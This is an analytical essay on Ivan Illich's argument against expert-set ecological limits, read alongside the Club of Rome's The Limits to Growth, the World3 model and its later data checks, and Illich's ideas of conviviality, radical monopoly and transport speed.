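# Ivan Illich on ecological limits: his case against expert management of survival and the Limits to Growth debate

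## The Limits to Growth report and how Illich came to the debate

Ivan Illich (1926–2002) was an Austrian-born Catholic priest and social critic who argued in the early 1970s that schools, hospitals, transport systems and other modern institutions do harm once they grow past a certain size. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study, persuaded many people that population and industry could not keep growing on a finite planet. Illich agreed that growth has limits. The dispute was partly about where growth has to stop, but Illich also objected to letting experts and planners set the limits. He wanted communities to choose their own through politics and law.

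### The Club of Rome and its report

The study came out of the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, economists, industrialists and civil servants. Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager, and Alexander King, head of science at the OECD, called its first meeting in Rome in April 1968. By 1972 it had about seventy members of 25 nationalities. None held public office, but they hoped to reach people who did. Anitra Thorhaug, a long-time member, described the method to Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf as "whispering into the ears of those in power" (*History of the Club of Rome*, 2026).

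In the summer of 1970 Jay Forrester, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), offered the Club of Rome his technique of system dynamics, which simulates how the parts of a system affect one another over time. The Volkswagen Foundation gave $200,000 for the work, and Dennis Meadows directed an international team at MIT. He wrote *The Limits to Growth* with three members of the team, Donella Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. The book concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years and would most probably end in a sudden and uncontrollable fall in population and industrial capacity. The four thought a stable alternative was possible and would be easier to reach the sooner people started.

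### How World3 works

The team's model, World3, tracks population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. It is very coarse. It uses one average population for the whole world, one generalised resource to represent every metal and fuel, and one class of long-lived pollutants. It leaves out national borders and political processes.

Population and capital each feed their own growth. If b is the yearly birth rate and d the death rate, a population P grows by (b − d) × P in a year, so the more people there are, the more people the next year adds. Capital behaves similarly because factories make machines for other factories, and the stock grows whenever investment exceeds depreciation. Growth by a constant percentage is exponential. At 2 per cent a year, a quantity doubles about every 35 years. Meadows and colleagues call this self-reinforcing process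 a positive feedback loop. A negative feedback loop counteracts growth. For example, a larger population has less food per person, which raises the death rate and brings the population down.

Roughly a hundred causal links join these loops. Industry uses up resources, and as reserves shrink, extracting the same amount takes more and more capital. Pollution shortens lives and cuts harvests. Many of the links are nonlinear. Extra food, for example, adds years to life in a hungry population but almost none in a well-fed one. World3 has 12 state variables, according to *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025), and its feedbacks and delays make an exact solution very hard to work out on paper. The team instead ran the model forward in time on a computer and looked at the general shape of the curves.

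Delays cause much of the damage. The team calculated what would happen if the world began cutting its use of the pesticide DDT in 1970 and reached zero in 2000. Because the DDT already in the air and the sea would continue moving up the food chain, the level in fish would keep rising for more than ten years after the cuts began and return to its 1970 level only in 1995. Population also responds with a delay, since a large generation of children will go on to have children even if each family is small.

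Hunger, pollution and costly resources slow growth only after a delay, while growth adds a larger amount every year. Population and capital therefore overshoot, passing the level the earth can sustain before anything stops them. The oversized economy then depletes reserves and damages soil, which lowers the sustainable level itself. Deer without predators do something similar when they strip their range. The collapse is the fall in population and capital that follows.

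### The standard run and the stabilised run

For the standard run, the team assumed no great change in human values or in the way the world economy had worked since 1900. They gave the model enough resources for 250 years at 1970 rates of use. Up to 1970 the curves roughly follow history, with population rising from 1.6 to 3.5 billion and about 95 per cent of the resources of 1900 still unused. Exponential growth then depletes the reserves. Industry has to put more of its capital into extraction and has less to reinvest, until investment no longer covers depreciation and the industrial base collapses. Farming and health care collapse with it because they have come to depend on fertiliser, machinery and fuel. Population keeps rising at first, then falls as hunger and the loss of health services raise the death rate. Meadows and colleagues attached no meaning to the exact dates, but they were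 confident that growth would stop before 2100. When they doubled the resources, industry grew for a few more years before pollution caused the collapse instead.

The team next looked for a run that avoided collapse and met everyone's basic material needs. Holding births equal to deaths from 1975 was not enough, because capital kept growing and used up the resources. Freezing capital as well, from 1985, prevented the sudden collapse, though shortages wore industry down later on. In the first run that they labelled stabilised, births equal deaths from 1975 and industrial capital stops growing in 1990. Six further changes all start in 1975:

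- Industry uses a quarter as much of the nonrenewable resources per unit of output as in 1970.
- People shift their spending from factory goods towards services such as education and health.
- Industry and farming release a quarter as much pollution per unit of output as in 1970.
- Capital goes into growing enough food for everyone, even where that does not pay.
- Farming gives priority to keeping the soil fertile, for instance by composting city waste.
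- Industrial equipment lasts longer.

The population in this run settles slightly above that of the early 1970s. People have more than twice as much food per person as in 1970 and live nearly 70 years on average. Average income is about $1,800, which was then the European average. Nobody on the team expected births to match deaths overnight, so they also tried a looser version in which couples have perfect birth control and want two children on average, and industrial output per head stays near its 1975 level. Population then grows much larger and people live less well. Starting the same policies in 2000 makes the outcome far worse, because the 25 years of waiting use up about as many resources as the version without the delay uses in 125 years.

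Meadows and colleagues were open about what such a run leaves out. They called the rule that births equal deaths an experimental device, "not necessarily a political recommendation", and wrote that the model could not show how to reach the stable levels. They also admitted that ranking one run above another brings in the modeller's own values. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) goes much further, treating the design of the scenarios as a ranking of possible societies in which every path that relies on growth, capitalist or socialist, leads to collapse. That is a fair description of the runs, but the ranking could still be correct if the physical limits lie where the team put them. The Club's executive committee was less hesitant about politics and called for planned measures in a commentary printed with the report.

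### How the model has fared

Early critics objected mainly that the modellers relied heavily on weak data and left little room for prices and technical change. In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus criticised Forrester's earlier world model as "measurement without data", and others argued that scarcity raises prices, which encourages people to find substitutes. Later checks have been more favourable to World3. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared recent data with four scenarios from a later version of the model. In her summary, the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), the two best fits were a scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse through pollution, and one with exceptional technical progress, which ends in a milder decline. The stabilised world fit worst. *Recalibration of limits to growth*, by Nebel,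 Kling and colleagues (2023), used a computer to adjust the model's parameters to some fifty years of data. This cut the overall error by 18 per cent against the business-as-usual run, but the curves still overshot and collapsed through resource depletion, turning down between 2024 and 2030. The newest check, Warm's guest blog post *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026), adds little weight to the other two. It uses motor vehicles as a proxy and puts the peak of industry at the present and the start of population decline at about 2030.

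Comparisons of this kind can show that the model has not gone badly wrong so far, but they cannot confirm the collapse. Nearly all the data come from the period when the curves are still rising, and simply extending past trends might fit that period just as well. Herrington points out that for several variables the scenarios separate clearly only after 2020. Much of the data is also indirect. Nebel and colleagues used carbon dioxide to represent all pollution and fossil fuel consumption to represent all nonrenewable resources, the two sectors that determine how growth ends. Their best-fitting parameters include a labour force participation of 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age, so a closer fit does not always make the model more realistic. They trust World3 only up to the peak because they expect social and economic relationships to change once a collapse begins.

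### Illich, CIDOC and the second watershed

Illich came to the subject of limits through his work on schools. He had fallen out with the Vatican, in part because he opposed most American missionary work in Latin America. As David Cayley recounts in *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him*, the Church put him through a formal inquisition in Rome in 1968 and banned his institute the following year, and he then withdrew from its service. The institute was the Center for Intercultural Documentation (CIDOC) in Cuernavaca, Mexico, which he ran with its co-founder Valentina Borremans until 1976. The educator Paulo Freire and the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm were among those who discussed his ideas there.

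By 1970 the group at CIDOC had concluded from its work on compulsory schooling that a society that wants people to learn from one another must limit industrial growth. According to Illich's chapter in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, the Spanish edition of Willem Oltmans's interview collection *On Growth*, the group then came to see the mass production of education as a pattern for other industries, and turned first to professional health care. They expected services, like factories, to have harmful side effects.

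Illich used the word "tool" for both schools and factories so that he could discuss them together. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) a tool is any rationally designed means, from a drill or a power station to a school curriculum or a marriage law. A tool is convivial when people can use it for their own purposes without being controlled by others. Anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, without needing a certificate or keeping others from using it, and nobody has to use it. Illich's test for conviviality does not depend on how advanced a device is. The telephone passes because a caller with a coin can say anything to anyone. A convivial society is built on such tools, though Illich leaves room in it for trains, some schools and some centralised production.

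Illich's main example of how tools change as they grow is medicine. Around 1913, he writes, a patient with one of the standard diseases began to have a better than even chance of getting an effective treatment from a medical graduate. This was medicine's first watershed, and in the years around it clean water, soap, aspirin and quinine did measurable good. After that, each further step in professional medicine brought less benefit. By about 1955, in Illich's dating, medicine had passed its second watershed, the point past which an institution's further growth does more harm than good even by its own purpose, in this case health. Medicine was now producing illness of its own, such as drug-resistant infections and genetic damage from prenatal X-rays. It had also pushed relatives and friends out of the care of the sick, which created more demand for doctors than they could meet.

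Illich says that his argument does not depend on accepting the two dates, which he supports very unequally. The first rests on the odds of an effective treatment, which one could measure. For the second he gives examples of harm, but then denies that society has any quantitative standard for adding up things like loneliness and prolonged suffering. Still, his idea describes a possibility that World3 leaves out. In the model, more services per head improve health and lower the death rate, and the stabilised run triples services per head. If Illich is right, a world could stay within its physical limits and keep expanding medicine and schooling long after they had stopped helping.

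### The chronology, 1971–1974

*Tools for Conviviality* appeared a year after the report, but its drafts are older, so it did not begin as an answer to it. Illich and Borremans wrote their first paper on several kinds of limits in 1971, in Spanish. Illich (1978) recalls in *La convivencialidad*, the Spanish edition of the book, that a group of mainly Chileans, Peruvians and Mexicans met at CIDOC in January 1972 to discuss its thesis. The thesis was that some means of production have technical features that make them impossible to control politically, and that only a society that agrees on a common ceiling for such features has any political alternatives.

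That same month Illich took a version, prepared with his friend Greer Taylor, to a conference on law in Ottawa. The meeting helps explain why his book relies so heavily on the common law. In March 1972, the month *The Limits to Growth* came out, the Paris journal *Esprit* published a French version, reworked for a symposium in Cyprus, with replies from critics. Illich's book grew out of seminars at CIDOC that summer.

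A recording of a talk, apparently given in New York, is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the transcript, *Overgrowth* (2013), Illich discusses six dimensions in which institutions outgrow their use: pollution, monopoly, addiction, polarization, lawlessness and dysfunctionality. The transcribers could date the talk only to 1971 or 1972.

Illich's analysis began with schooling, not as a reply to the report, and pollution was one of several problems he addressed. He may well have known that a study was coming, since Forrester had shown the Club a global model in 1970 and published *World Dynamics* in 1971. *Energy and Equity*, Illich's essay on transport and energy use, followed in 1973 and 1974. Oltmans's *On Growth*, published in 1974, includes an interview in which Illich discussed the report directly.

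## Deciding what to limit and at what level

In *On Growth*, Oltmans (1974) suggested to Illich that the Club of Rome was trying to change the people at the top of society, while Illich wanted a revolution at its foundations. Illich did not take up the contrast, but answered that Peccei, Forrester and Meadows had done "a very major service" by making many people see that the production of goods cannot grow forever, though he also thought this was obvious. He added that services have limits of the same kind. In his view, the ecological limits on goods were only part of a larger set of limits.

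### Services in a world without growth

Meadows and colleagues saw services very differently. Their chapter on equilibrium describes a state in which only population and capital need to stay constant. Any activity that uses few irreplaceable resources and does little environmental damage might grow indefinitely. They wrote that education, art, music, religion, basic research, athletics and social life "could flourish", and they expected better production methods to free up time for them. They also named "universal and unlimited education" among the new freedoms that might arise.

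*The Limits to Growth* includes service capital in the capital that stays constant, so once the world reached equilibrium, services could grow only slowly, through better technology. But in the stabilised run, services expand a great deal before equilibrium.

Illich would have accepted much of that list, since people can sing, pray and talk to one another without an industry. He would have objected to education and, by extension, health care. By education he meant a service that schools produce and pupils consume, as distinct from learning. In *Tools for Conviviality* he describes a society with clean, limited production of goods and unlimited growth in services as merely the "next model" of industrial society, and says he wants something else.

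Illich and *The Limits to Growth* disagreed most about what to limit. The book proposed more spending on schools and clinics, which Illich saw as part of the problem. More runs of World3 could not settle the disagreement, because the model assumes that services benefit people. Settling it requires evidence about how schooling and medicine affect people at different scales. "Unlimited education" could mean unlimited learning, which Illich would have welcomed, but the model measures services per person.

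### The multiple balance

Illich proposed a balance across several dimensions of human life, any of which overgrown tools can upset, rather than a single environmental limit. This report calls it the multiple balance. *Tools for Conviviality* describes six dimensions.

One is the balance between people and their physical surroundings, which tools upset by using up resources and releasing poisons. Illich writes that traffic in Mexico City had increased for years while the sky stayed clear. Then smog set in within a couple of years and soon became worse than in Los Angeles.

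Another balance is between what people do for themselves and what they have to obtain ready-made. Tools that upset it create what Illich calls a radical monopoly. In an ordinary monopoly, one brand dominates. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink in Nicaragua, a thirsty person could still drink water. In a radical monopoly, a whole type of product dominates, and people lose the ability to meet the need without it. A generation before Illich wrote, a Mexican family needed professionals only to dig the grave and bless the body. In the 1960s funeral homes took control of new cemeteries and began selling packages that included the coffin, the church service and embalming. Legislators were now making the undertaker compulsory, and lower prices would not return to families the work they used to do.

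Overprogramming upsets the balance between what people pick up from ordinary life and what they have to be taught. Specialised tools need trained users as well as trained operators. When Venezuela and Brazil moved people from self-built slums into high-rise flats, social workers had to teach some tenants not to keep pigs on eleventh-floor balconies or grow beans in the bath.

Polarisation concerns the power that big tools give to their few operators. Their time then seems so valuable that they receive further privileges. On a Guatemalan building site, for example, only the engineer had an air-conditioned trailer and flights to the capital. Illich thought evening out incomes would barely affect this, because it would equalise what people consume without changing who has control.

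The trouble with obsolescence is the pace of change. A manufacturer that retools for a new model needs a large market for it, and the easiest way to get one is to make the old model seem inadequate. Ford might stop supplying parts for its 1955 cars, or the police might ban old cars that lack the latest safety features. Illich worried more about law and custom, because people judge a new case by comparing it with earlier ones, and the earlier ones stop being useful if circumstances change too quickly.

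The sixth and last item is frustration, when a tool defeats its own purpose without yet destroying anything larger. Illich's main example is commuters who spend more time travelling as vehicles get faster. Carl Mitcham (1991), in an essay also called *Tools for Conviviality*, reads frustration as the interplay of the other five items. Illich's text better supports reading it as a separate balance, between what people give up for a tool and what they get back from it.

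The six overlap a good deal, and a car could appear under all of them. They work best as a list of things to check, since a tool can pass one check and fail another. Illich thought, for example, that even clean and equally distributed electricity could support an intolerable radical monopoly.

### The reply to Ehrlich and Commoner

Illich used this list against the two best-known American environmentalists of the time, both biologists. Paul Ehrlich stressed population growth and excessive consumption, while Barry Commoner blamed mainly faulty technology. Illich accepted that all three trends were real, but he called the dispute "one-dimensional". If only the physical environment is in danger, all that is left to argue about is which trend does the most damage and which is easiest to reverse.

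Illich traced affluence, faulty technology and overpopulation each to an upset in one of the other balances. People depend on affluence because radical monopolies have left them unable to manage without it. Faulty technology comes from treating means as ends. Overpopulation, he thought, results from a distorted balance of learning, since nobody can train people into restraint while everything around them is built for consumption. The population link is the least convincing, and he offers little evidence for it. But he was no less alarmed than Ehrlich. He called voluntary contraception absolutely necessary and gave the world ten years to adopt it.

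Illich also argued that antipollution devices work only if total output falls. Otherwise, they push the waste out of sight, into the future or onto the poor. Cleaning up after a large local industry takes equipment, materials and energy, and producing those can do several times the damage elsewhere. Replacing coal with nuclear power exchanges smog now for radiation later. Moving refineries abroad spares Americans the smell but exposes Venezuelans to it. Even a device that does clean the air raises the price of the product, so part of the improvement comes from fewer poor people being able to afford to drive.

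Harm can move in these ways, but Illich gives no figures, and his general rule is too strong. A filter may well prevent more damage than its manufacture causes, so each case has to be checked. Illich was closer to Meadows and colleagues than his tone suggests on the need for more than cleaner machines, since their stabilised run also stops the growth of capital.

### Survival barriers and chosen limits

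In his discussion of frustration, Illich distinguishes survival barriers from politically chosen limits. A survival barrier is the level of production or power beyond which life or society is destroyed, and it applies to every industrial society whatever its people want. It need not be ecological, because Illich thought people could perish from the loss of language, law and myth as well as from smog. A politically chosen limit is one that a community sets for itself, usually well inside the barrier, because of the kind of life it prefers, so these limits can differ between communities.

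He uses transport to show how the ceiling drops as more of the balances are considered. Protecting the environment might rule out only supersonic aircraft. Avoiding polarisation could rule out air travel altogether, and avoiding radical monopoly could rule out cars. A community might even give up fast public transport to keep the time and money people spend on travel in proportion to what they get from it.

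Meadows and colleagues also wanted each society to choose its levels of population and capital within the physical limits, according to its own values. They noted that the levels must be lower the longer the society wants the equilibrium to last. They saw these choices mostly as trade-offs, such as more people against more wealth, or wilderness against cars. Illich thought a society would reach other thresholds before the physical limits, and could seriously damage itself by crossing them while it still had plenty of resources.

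### Energy and the speed of a car

In *Energy and Equity*, Illich (1973) made this claim about energy. He argued that motors help make people more equal up to some level of power per person, above which more energy means less equal control over it. He held that this social threshold is "undoubtedly lower" than the one at which energy use destroys nature, so rich countries might collapse socially before they choked on their own waste. Clean power would not answer his objection, which was to the quantity of energy used. Leão (2023), in *Imagination lost*, makes the same point about electric cars, which leave a city built around driving just as hard to walk in.

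That claim relies heavily on the word "undoubtedly." Illich's evidence comes from passenger traffic, which he chose because a vehicle's power shows up as speed, which is easy to measure. The typical American man, he wrote, gives his car more than 1,600 hours a year and covers 7,500 miles. That works out to 4.7 miles per hour, which Illich gives as less than five.

The hours include driving, idling, looking for a parking space, and working to pay for the car, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. Suppose a driver averages v miles per hour from door to door and works k hours to pay for each mile. Every mile then takes 1/v + k hours, so the effective speed is 1/(1/v + k). The effective speed cannot exceed 1/k, however fast the car goes.

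Illich does not break down the 1,600 hours, but at an assumed average speed of 25 miles per hour, the journeys take 300 hours and leave 1,300 hours of work. Doubling the speed to 50 saves 150 hours and raises the effective speed only from 4.7 to 5.2 miles per hour. Even instant travel at the same cost would raise it only to 5.8. Doubling the driver's wage at the original speed would raise it to 7.9. The calculation therefore shows that cars take up many hours of life, particularly for people on low pay, but not that speed is to blame. To show that, Illich needs costs to rise with speed. He says they do, because faster vehicles need more fuel, better roads and more space, but he does not say by how much.

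He left out time spent in hospitals, traffic courts and garages, which would lower the figure. He also gave the car no credit for carrying passengers and luggage or for keeping travellers dry in the rain, and he did not work out the same figure for a cyclist, who also has to earn the price of a bicycle.

The comparison with walking is shakier still. Illich writes that people in countries without a transport industry "manage to do the same" on foot, using 3 to 8 per cent of their society's time where Americans use 28. The 28 per cent is roughly 1,600 hours as a share of a year of sixteen-hour days. On that basis the walkers spend some 175 to 470 hours a year, and at his walking speed of three to four miles per hour they cover between about 500 and 1,900 miles, far short of the driver's 7,500. It is also odd to compare a typical male driver with whole societies, children included.

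Illich would answer that the extra miles are mostly no gain, because vehicles "create remoteness which they alone can shrink." Ambulances allow clinics to move beyond the distance a parent can carry a sick child, and then everybody needs a vehicle to get there. An effective speed of 4.7 miles per hour doesn't show whether people travel further because cars have pushed the clinic and the shops away, which is a loss, or because they are seeing a friend or taking a better job, which is a benefit.

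Illich admitted that little research existed when he wrote. Jean-Pierre Dupuy later calculated what he called the "generalised speed" of French motorists on the same principle, in an annex to Illich's *Énergie et équité* (1975), and developed the argument in two books with Illich's colleague Jean Robert. In *Introduction to The age of systems in Illich's later thinking*, Robert (2023) reports that motor vehicles average about 9 miles per hour over the day in large cities with an underground railway, which is slower than an easy bicycle ride. This figure is road speed alone, without working hours, so it avoids most of the objections above, but it applies only to big cities.

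### Why bicycle speed?

Illich put the critical speed at about 15 miles per hour, or 25 kilometres per hour in the French edition. He wrote that wherever some vehicle passed this speed, people began to run short of time because of traffic. He was flexible about the ceiling, and elsewhere described a good transport system with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. But 15 is hard to defend as a turning point. Railways passed it in the same decades that factories and cities transformed daily life in other ways, so it is difficult to single out speed as the cause. The threshold also fits poorly with his own history. He says that passenger trains gave their best return on travellers' time around the mid-nineteenth century, and in the same passage mentions Napoleon III's claim to have travelled at 96 kilometres per hour by 1855.

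He has a better case on energy and space. A cyclist goes three or four times as fast as a walker and uses a fifth of the energy over the same distance. By Illich's figures, taking 40,000 people across a bridge in an hour requires twelve lanes for cars and two for bicycles. But automated trains need only three, so the comparison is a much stronger argument against cars than against speed.

### Are there natural scales?

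The problem with the 15-mile threshold recurs throughout the multiple balance. Illich told Oltmans that several of its dimensions have an identifiable "natural scale", a size beyond which an enterprise first defeats its own purpose and then threatens society, but he mostly asserts that these scales exist. Mitcham observes that *Tools for Conviviality* has no bibliography and only two footnotes. He also objects to using the word "tool" for both drills and school systems, since they become harmful in different ways. It makes sense to ask about energy and control when assessing machines, but for an institution one would look at how many people deal with one another and how its bureaucracy is arranged.

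Speed has a unit, but the balance of learning and the loss of tradition have no obvious one, so it is hard to say how a community would know that it was approaching a threshold in either. Illich's partial defence is that he thought analysis could find only the range in which a threshold lies, and left the exact limit to politics. A town can decide that it wants slower traffic without appealing to a law of nature, but it needs evidence to claim that its political life will decay above a certain speed, and Illich repeatedly made claims of that sort. His examples show clearly that a harm exists, but most of them give very little indication of the level at which it begins.

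### Illich's later doubts

Illich also grew uneasy with *Tools for Conviviality*, but for a different reason. Leão quotes a conversation with David Cayley, published in 1992, in which Illich said the book was as close as he could come around 1972 to principles for political action. He feared that much of what had made him believe in it had since changed.

By then Illich thought the age of tools was ending. Robert explains that a tool is separate from the person who uses it and serves that person's intentions. Illich came to believe that many devices had stopped fitting this description sometime between 1970 and 1980, while words from cybernetics and systems analysis were spreading into ordinary speech. He now described a system as an arrangement of feedback loops that seeks to survive by keeping an "informational balance". Cayley (2021), in *Gaia and the Path of the Earth*, also reports that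 Illich disagreed with James Lovelock's hypothesis that the earth as a whole regulates itself.

This is awkward for the earlier book, which is full of the same vocabulary. There Illich described human life as a "homeostasis", a self-maintaining balance with parameters and ranges, and named the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster among his main influences. People who picture their lives as a system to be kept in balance can easily conclude that someone ought to monitor and adjust it. Silja Samerski's *Tools for degrowth* (2018) instead emphasizes Illich's view that a meaningful limit has to defend a part of life outside production and consumption altogether. Such a limit is closer to the Mexican family burying its own dead than to a measurable threshold.

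## What goes wrong when experts set the limits

In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich already feared a government that would monitor and adjust human life to keep it in balance. He called it a "bureaucratic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state, and thought the wish to save the environment could bring it about. He makes this argument in separate passages on ecology, science and the coming crisis of industry.

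### From fear to the remaking of people

The trouble begins with the dispute between Ehrlich and Commoner, which made survival look like a technical problem of how many people the earth can carry and at what level of production. Planners can answer that kind of question and then ask for the power to act on the answer. For Illich, that power would extend to reproduction, production, consumption and even people's expectations. He thought that people frightened by growing population and shrinking resources would hand over the decision themselves, without a coup, and that a majority might at first submit.

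The experts would then set limits in every dimension just short of the point where further production means destruction, though a community that chose its own limit could stop much earlier. Illich does not explain why experts would go so close, but his account of managers suggests a reason. Managers have power because their institutions produce things. He writes that they may cap output when a cap brings larger benefits, but they cannot reverse the structure of what they run. To them, any gap between the cap and the survival barrier is lost production. Illich called the result a "kakotopia", a bad place, in which industry continues at the highest endurable level.

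Fisheries come close to this. The biologist Garrett Hardin, in a later encyclopedia entry for Econlib, wrote that governments often estimate the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that the fish can replace, and then restrict the fishing days or the total catch. Fishermen race to get their share and buy far too many boats. But experts do not always aim for the maximum. The political scientist William Ophuls told the newspaper editor Stephen McNamara that animal populations keep to about 60 per cent of what their habitat can support, and that 80 per cent would be well above a prudent level for people. Ophuls was resigned to much stronger government, but he still favoured a wide margin.

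Output can grow only until it reaches the limit of what the environment can withstand or what people can tolerate, whichever is lower. Illich argued that once cleaner machines raise the environmental limit, human tolerance becomes the most serious limit on growth, and industry can keep expanding only if people learn to put up with more.

Engineers would therefore start reshaping people. Illich predicted "psychogenetic tooling" and lives spent in a worldwide school and hospital that differed from a prison only in name. One of his models was *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community whose founder, Frazier, runs it by conditioning. Illich thought this work had already begun, because schools, medicine and social work increasingly fitted people to their machines. This only partly supports his case. If growing economies already adapt people in this way, expert limits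 are not the cause, though they might provide a new and more respectable reason to continue.

### Three charges against management

Illich says the bureaucratic management of survival is ethically and politically unacceptable and would be as futile as earlier attempts at mass therapy. He does not develop these three objections separately, but each has a different basis, so rejecting one does not require rejecting the others.

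Illich's ethical objection is that survival is not enough. He pointed out that people can survive in prison, and he wanted to protect justice and work that people define for themselves as well as survival. Managers who treat human beings as material to adjust give up justice and self-defined work for the sake of survival. This objection would hold even if the managers were kind and their plan worked.

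Illich's political objection was that a central authority might distribute goods equally and still leave a handful of people deciding how everyone uses energy and tools. He told Oltmans that an equal claim to what society produces has to go together with equal control over energy, which he called participatory justice, even if that meant using very little energy. He also didn't think a majority vote could make expert rule legitimate, because nobody can give up the right to decide what they will tolerate. Taken literally, this argument rules out too much, since people delegate decisions to surgeons and pilots every day. The argument is more convincing against a mandate that covers all of life and that voters cannot take back.

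Illich's claim that expert management is futile is a factual one, and his main example is birth control. He thought a specialised programme would begin with persuasion, fail, and escalate to enforced sterilisation and abortion. Persuasion would fail, in his view, because people who have learnt to depend on professionals for everything else will not manage contraception on their own. Yet he also says that the kakotopia could keep industry going at its highest endurable level, in which case management would achieve its own aim. The two claims are consistent only if "futile" means that managers cannot produce voluntary restraint or protect the non-physical balances.

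Edward Goldsmith, editor of the British magazine *The Ecologist*, gave a better reason for doubt. He told Oltmans that the environment contained some 500,000 pollutants, with 3,000 new ones every year, and that it was "pure fantasy" to expect scientists to monitor their combined effects. If he was right, nobody could hold industry just short of the barrier, because nobody would know where it was. Delays like those in World3 make this worse, since the damage shows up only after industry has crossed the barrier. This is a reason not to manage industry close to the barrier, but not a reason to reject experts who would keep it well away.

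### What experts cannot decide

Illich also wrote that communities that trust science too much leave it to experts to set the upper limits on growth, and that this mandate rests on a fallacy.

Part of the fallacy is to confuse what people can survive with what they will tolerate. In Illich's extreme example, Nazi doctors found out how long the average person survives torture, but not what anyone can tolerate. Tolerating something, in his sense, involves judging whether it is acceptable, and no one can learn that by measuring the body. An opinion poll would get closer, because people could at least give their own judgement, but someone else would still choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

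He also doubted that experts would restrain themselves, because a closed group of peers has an interest in extending its own knowledge and does not represent ordinary people. Illich expected such a group to set standards just below the level at which the public complains too forcefully, keeping people sullen but preventing a revolt. He gives no evidence for this in the passage, though his history of medicine, in which doctors steadily widen what counts as a medical matter, is meant to show something similar. *The Limits to Growth* is a poor example of a closed group, because the team published its assumptions and economists attacked them within a year.

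Illich also argues that "the world does not contain any information", because information arises only when a living being deals with the world. Books and computers are objects that can yield information to somebody who consults them. Data may likewise help people reach a decision, but people still have to make it. World3, for example, can show that one policy leads to a larger population with less food per head than another, but it cannot show which outcome people ought to want. Meadows and colleagues said much the same when they admitted that ranking the runs involved their own values.

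Illich thought the confusion reinforced itself. People first stop trusting their own judgement, then want experts to tell them what they know, and finally doubt that they can decide at all. He saw this in courts and parliaments, where judges and voters set aside their own evidence and chose more growth based on data they admitted they could not fully understand. Deference to experts had favoured growth in these cases, but he feared that the same habit would let experts manage the limits.

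### Systems analysis and the antigrowth elite

Illich distrusted the methods behind studies like *The Limits to Growth*. He wrote that governments treated the failures of schools, transport and courts as separate problems, each with its own report, tax and programme. Systems analysts promised to connect these problems. He expected this to lead only to more planning, centralisation and bureaucracy, because the analysts would look for better control over population, affluence and inefficient industry without asking whether the institutions should be so large. He summed this up as "The cure for bad management is more management." He warned that computers would soon determine each step in the growth of tools unless people recovered their commitment to shared procedures for making decisions.

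Illich thought computer models could be useful. In his discussion of speed, he suggests some questions for simulation studies. Who would gain if Calcutta limited its traffic to 10 miles per hour? What would Peru's military lose if the whole country kept to 20? These questions concern who would gain and lose under a limit that people might adopt, and a modeller could answer them without recommending anything. Illich's quarrel was therefore mostly with analysts who take present institutions as given and look for the settings that keep them running.

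Opponents of growth worried him too. He thought a well-organised elite with an antigrowth orthodoxy was probably already forming, and that it would be "highly undesirable". Such an elite would persuade people to accept limits on industrial output but leave the structure of industry alone. Only the existing bureaucracies had the machinery to enforce those limits, so the elite would provide the justification, while the bureaucrats gained power and made the elite their pawn. Illich also predicted a large, disciplined and labour-intensive sector that would control people by giving them jobs. He thought this stable industrial society would be even further from a convivial one than the growing society of his day.

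The mechanism is plausible, but Illich does not show that it would "inevitably" work this way, as he claims. Robert Olson of the University of Illinois saw the campaigners differently. He wrote in an April 1974 letter to The New York Review of Books that the ecology movement, the consumer movement and the warnings about growth had all come out of relatively free societies, and he wanted them to multiply. A movement that helps bring about a limit can go on to criticise the officials who enforce it.

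### Does the charge fit the Club of Rome?

Illich never lists the signs of a managed limit, but his text supplies several:

- The limit lies just short of disaster, or just short of the point at which people would revolt.
- Experts settle the level, and the people who have to live with it cannot contest it.
- It restricts output but leaves the tools and institutions that produce it unchanged.
- It is the same everywhere, whatever kind of life a community wants.
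- Educators, therapists and officials get more work, because someone has to train people to live with it.

No single sign is conclusive. For example, a ban on a poison that kills everyone might rightly be the same everywhere, since Illich held that every postindustrial society would have to respect the same survival barriers.

Illich's warning about managers can reasonably be read as an attack on the Club of Rome's report, but this is an inference. The Club seems an obvious target because it was an elite that warned against growth and tried to reach people in power. But Illich does not name the Club, its report or any of the MIT team in *Tools for Conviviality*, although the report came out before the summer seminar behind the book. In the passages on ecology, he argues with Ehrlich and Commoner. When Oltmans asked him about the Club, he praised the people behind the report.

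The commentary by the Club of Rome's executive committee gives some grounds for it. The Club wanted to warn of possible crises early enough for people to change their political, economic and social systems. *The Club of Rome on “The Limits to Growth” (1972)*, the abridged text in German History in Documents and Images, also calls for a global strategy, radical reform of institutions up to the level of "world polity", and joint long-term planning on an unprecedented scale. It asks the rich countries to use their position to organise a fairer distribution of wealth and income. Illich would have noticed that this request covers who receives the products but not who controls the tools, which also mattered to him.

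The same commentary says that any attempt to reach equilibrium by "planned measures" must ultimately rest on a basic change of values and goals among individuals and nations. This is much closer to Illich, who thought only a widely shared change of outlook would make people accept limits. But the committee could plan first and hope the values followed, whereas Illich did not believe anyone could engineer them.

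The charge seems to fit only partly. Meadows and colleagues did not want to run the world at its highest endurable output, and they left each society to choose its own mix of people and wealth within the physical limits. But the stabilised run leaves the main institutions in place and multiplies services, which Illich would have counted as more training and treatment. Dougald Hine, in *On the other shore of today’s Nile* (2025), writes that the quantitative account of limits "presses the case for technocracy". It can serve that purpose, but the report's readers did not have to use it that way.

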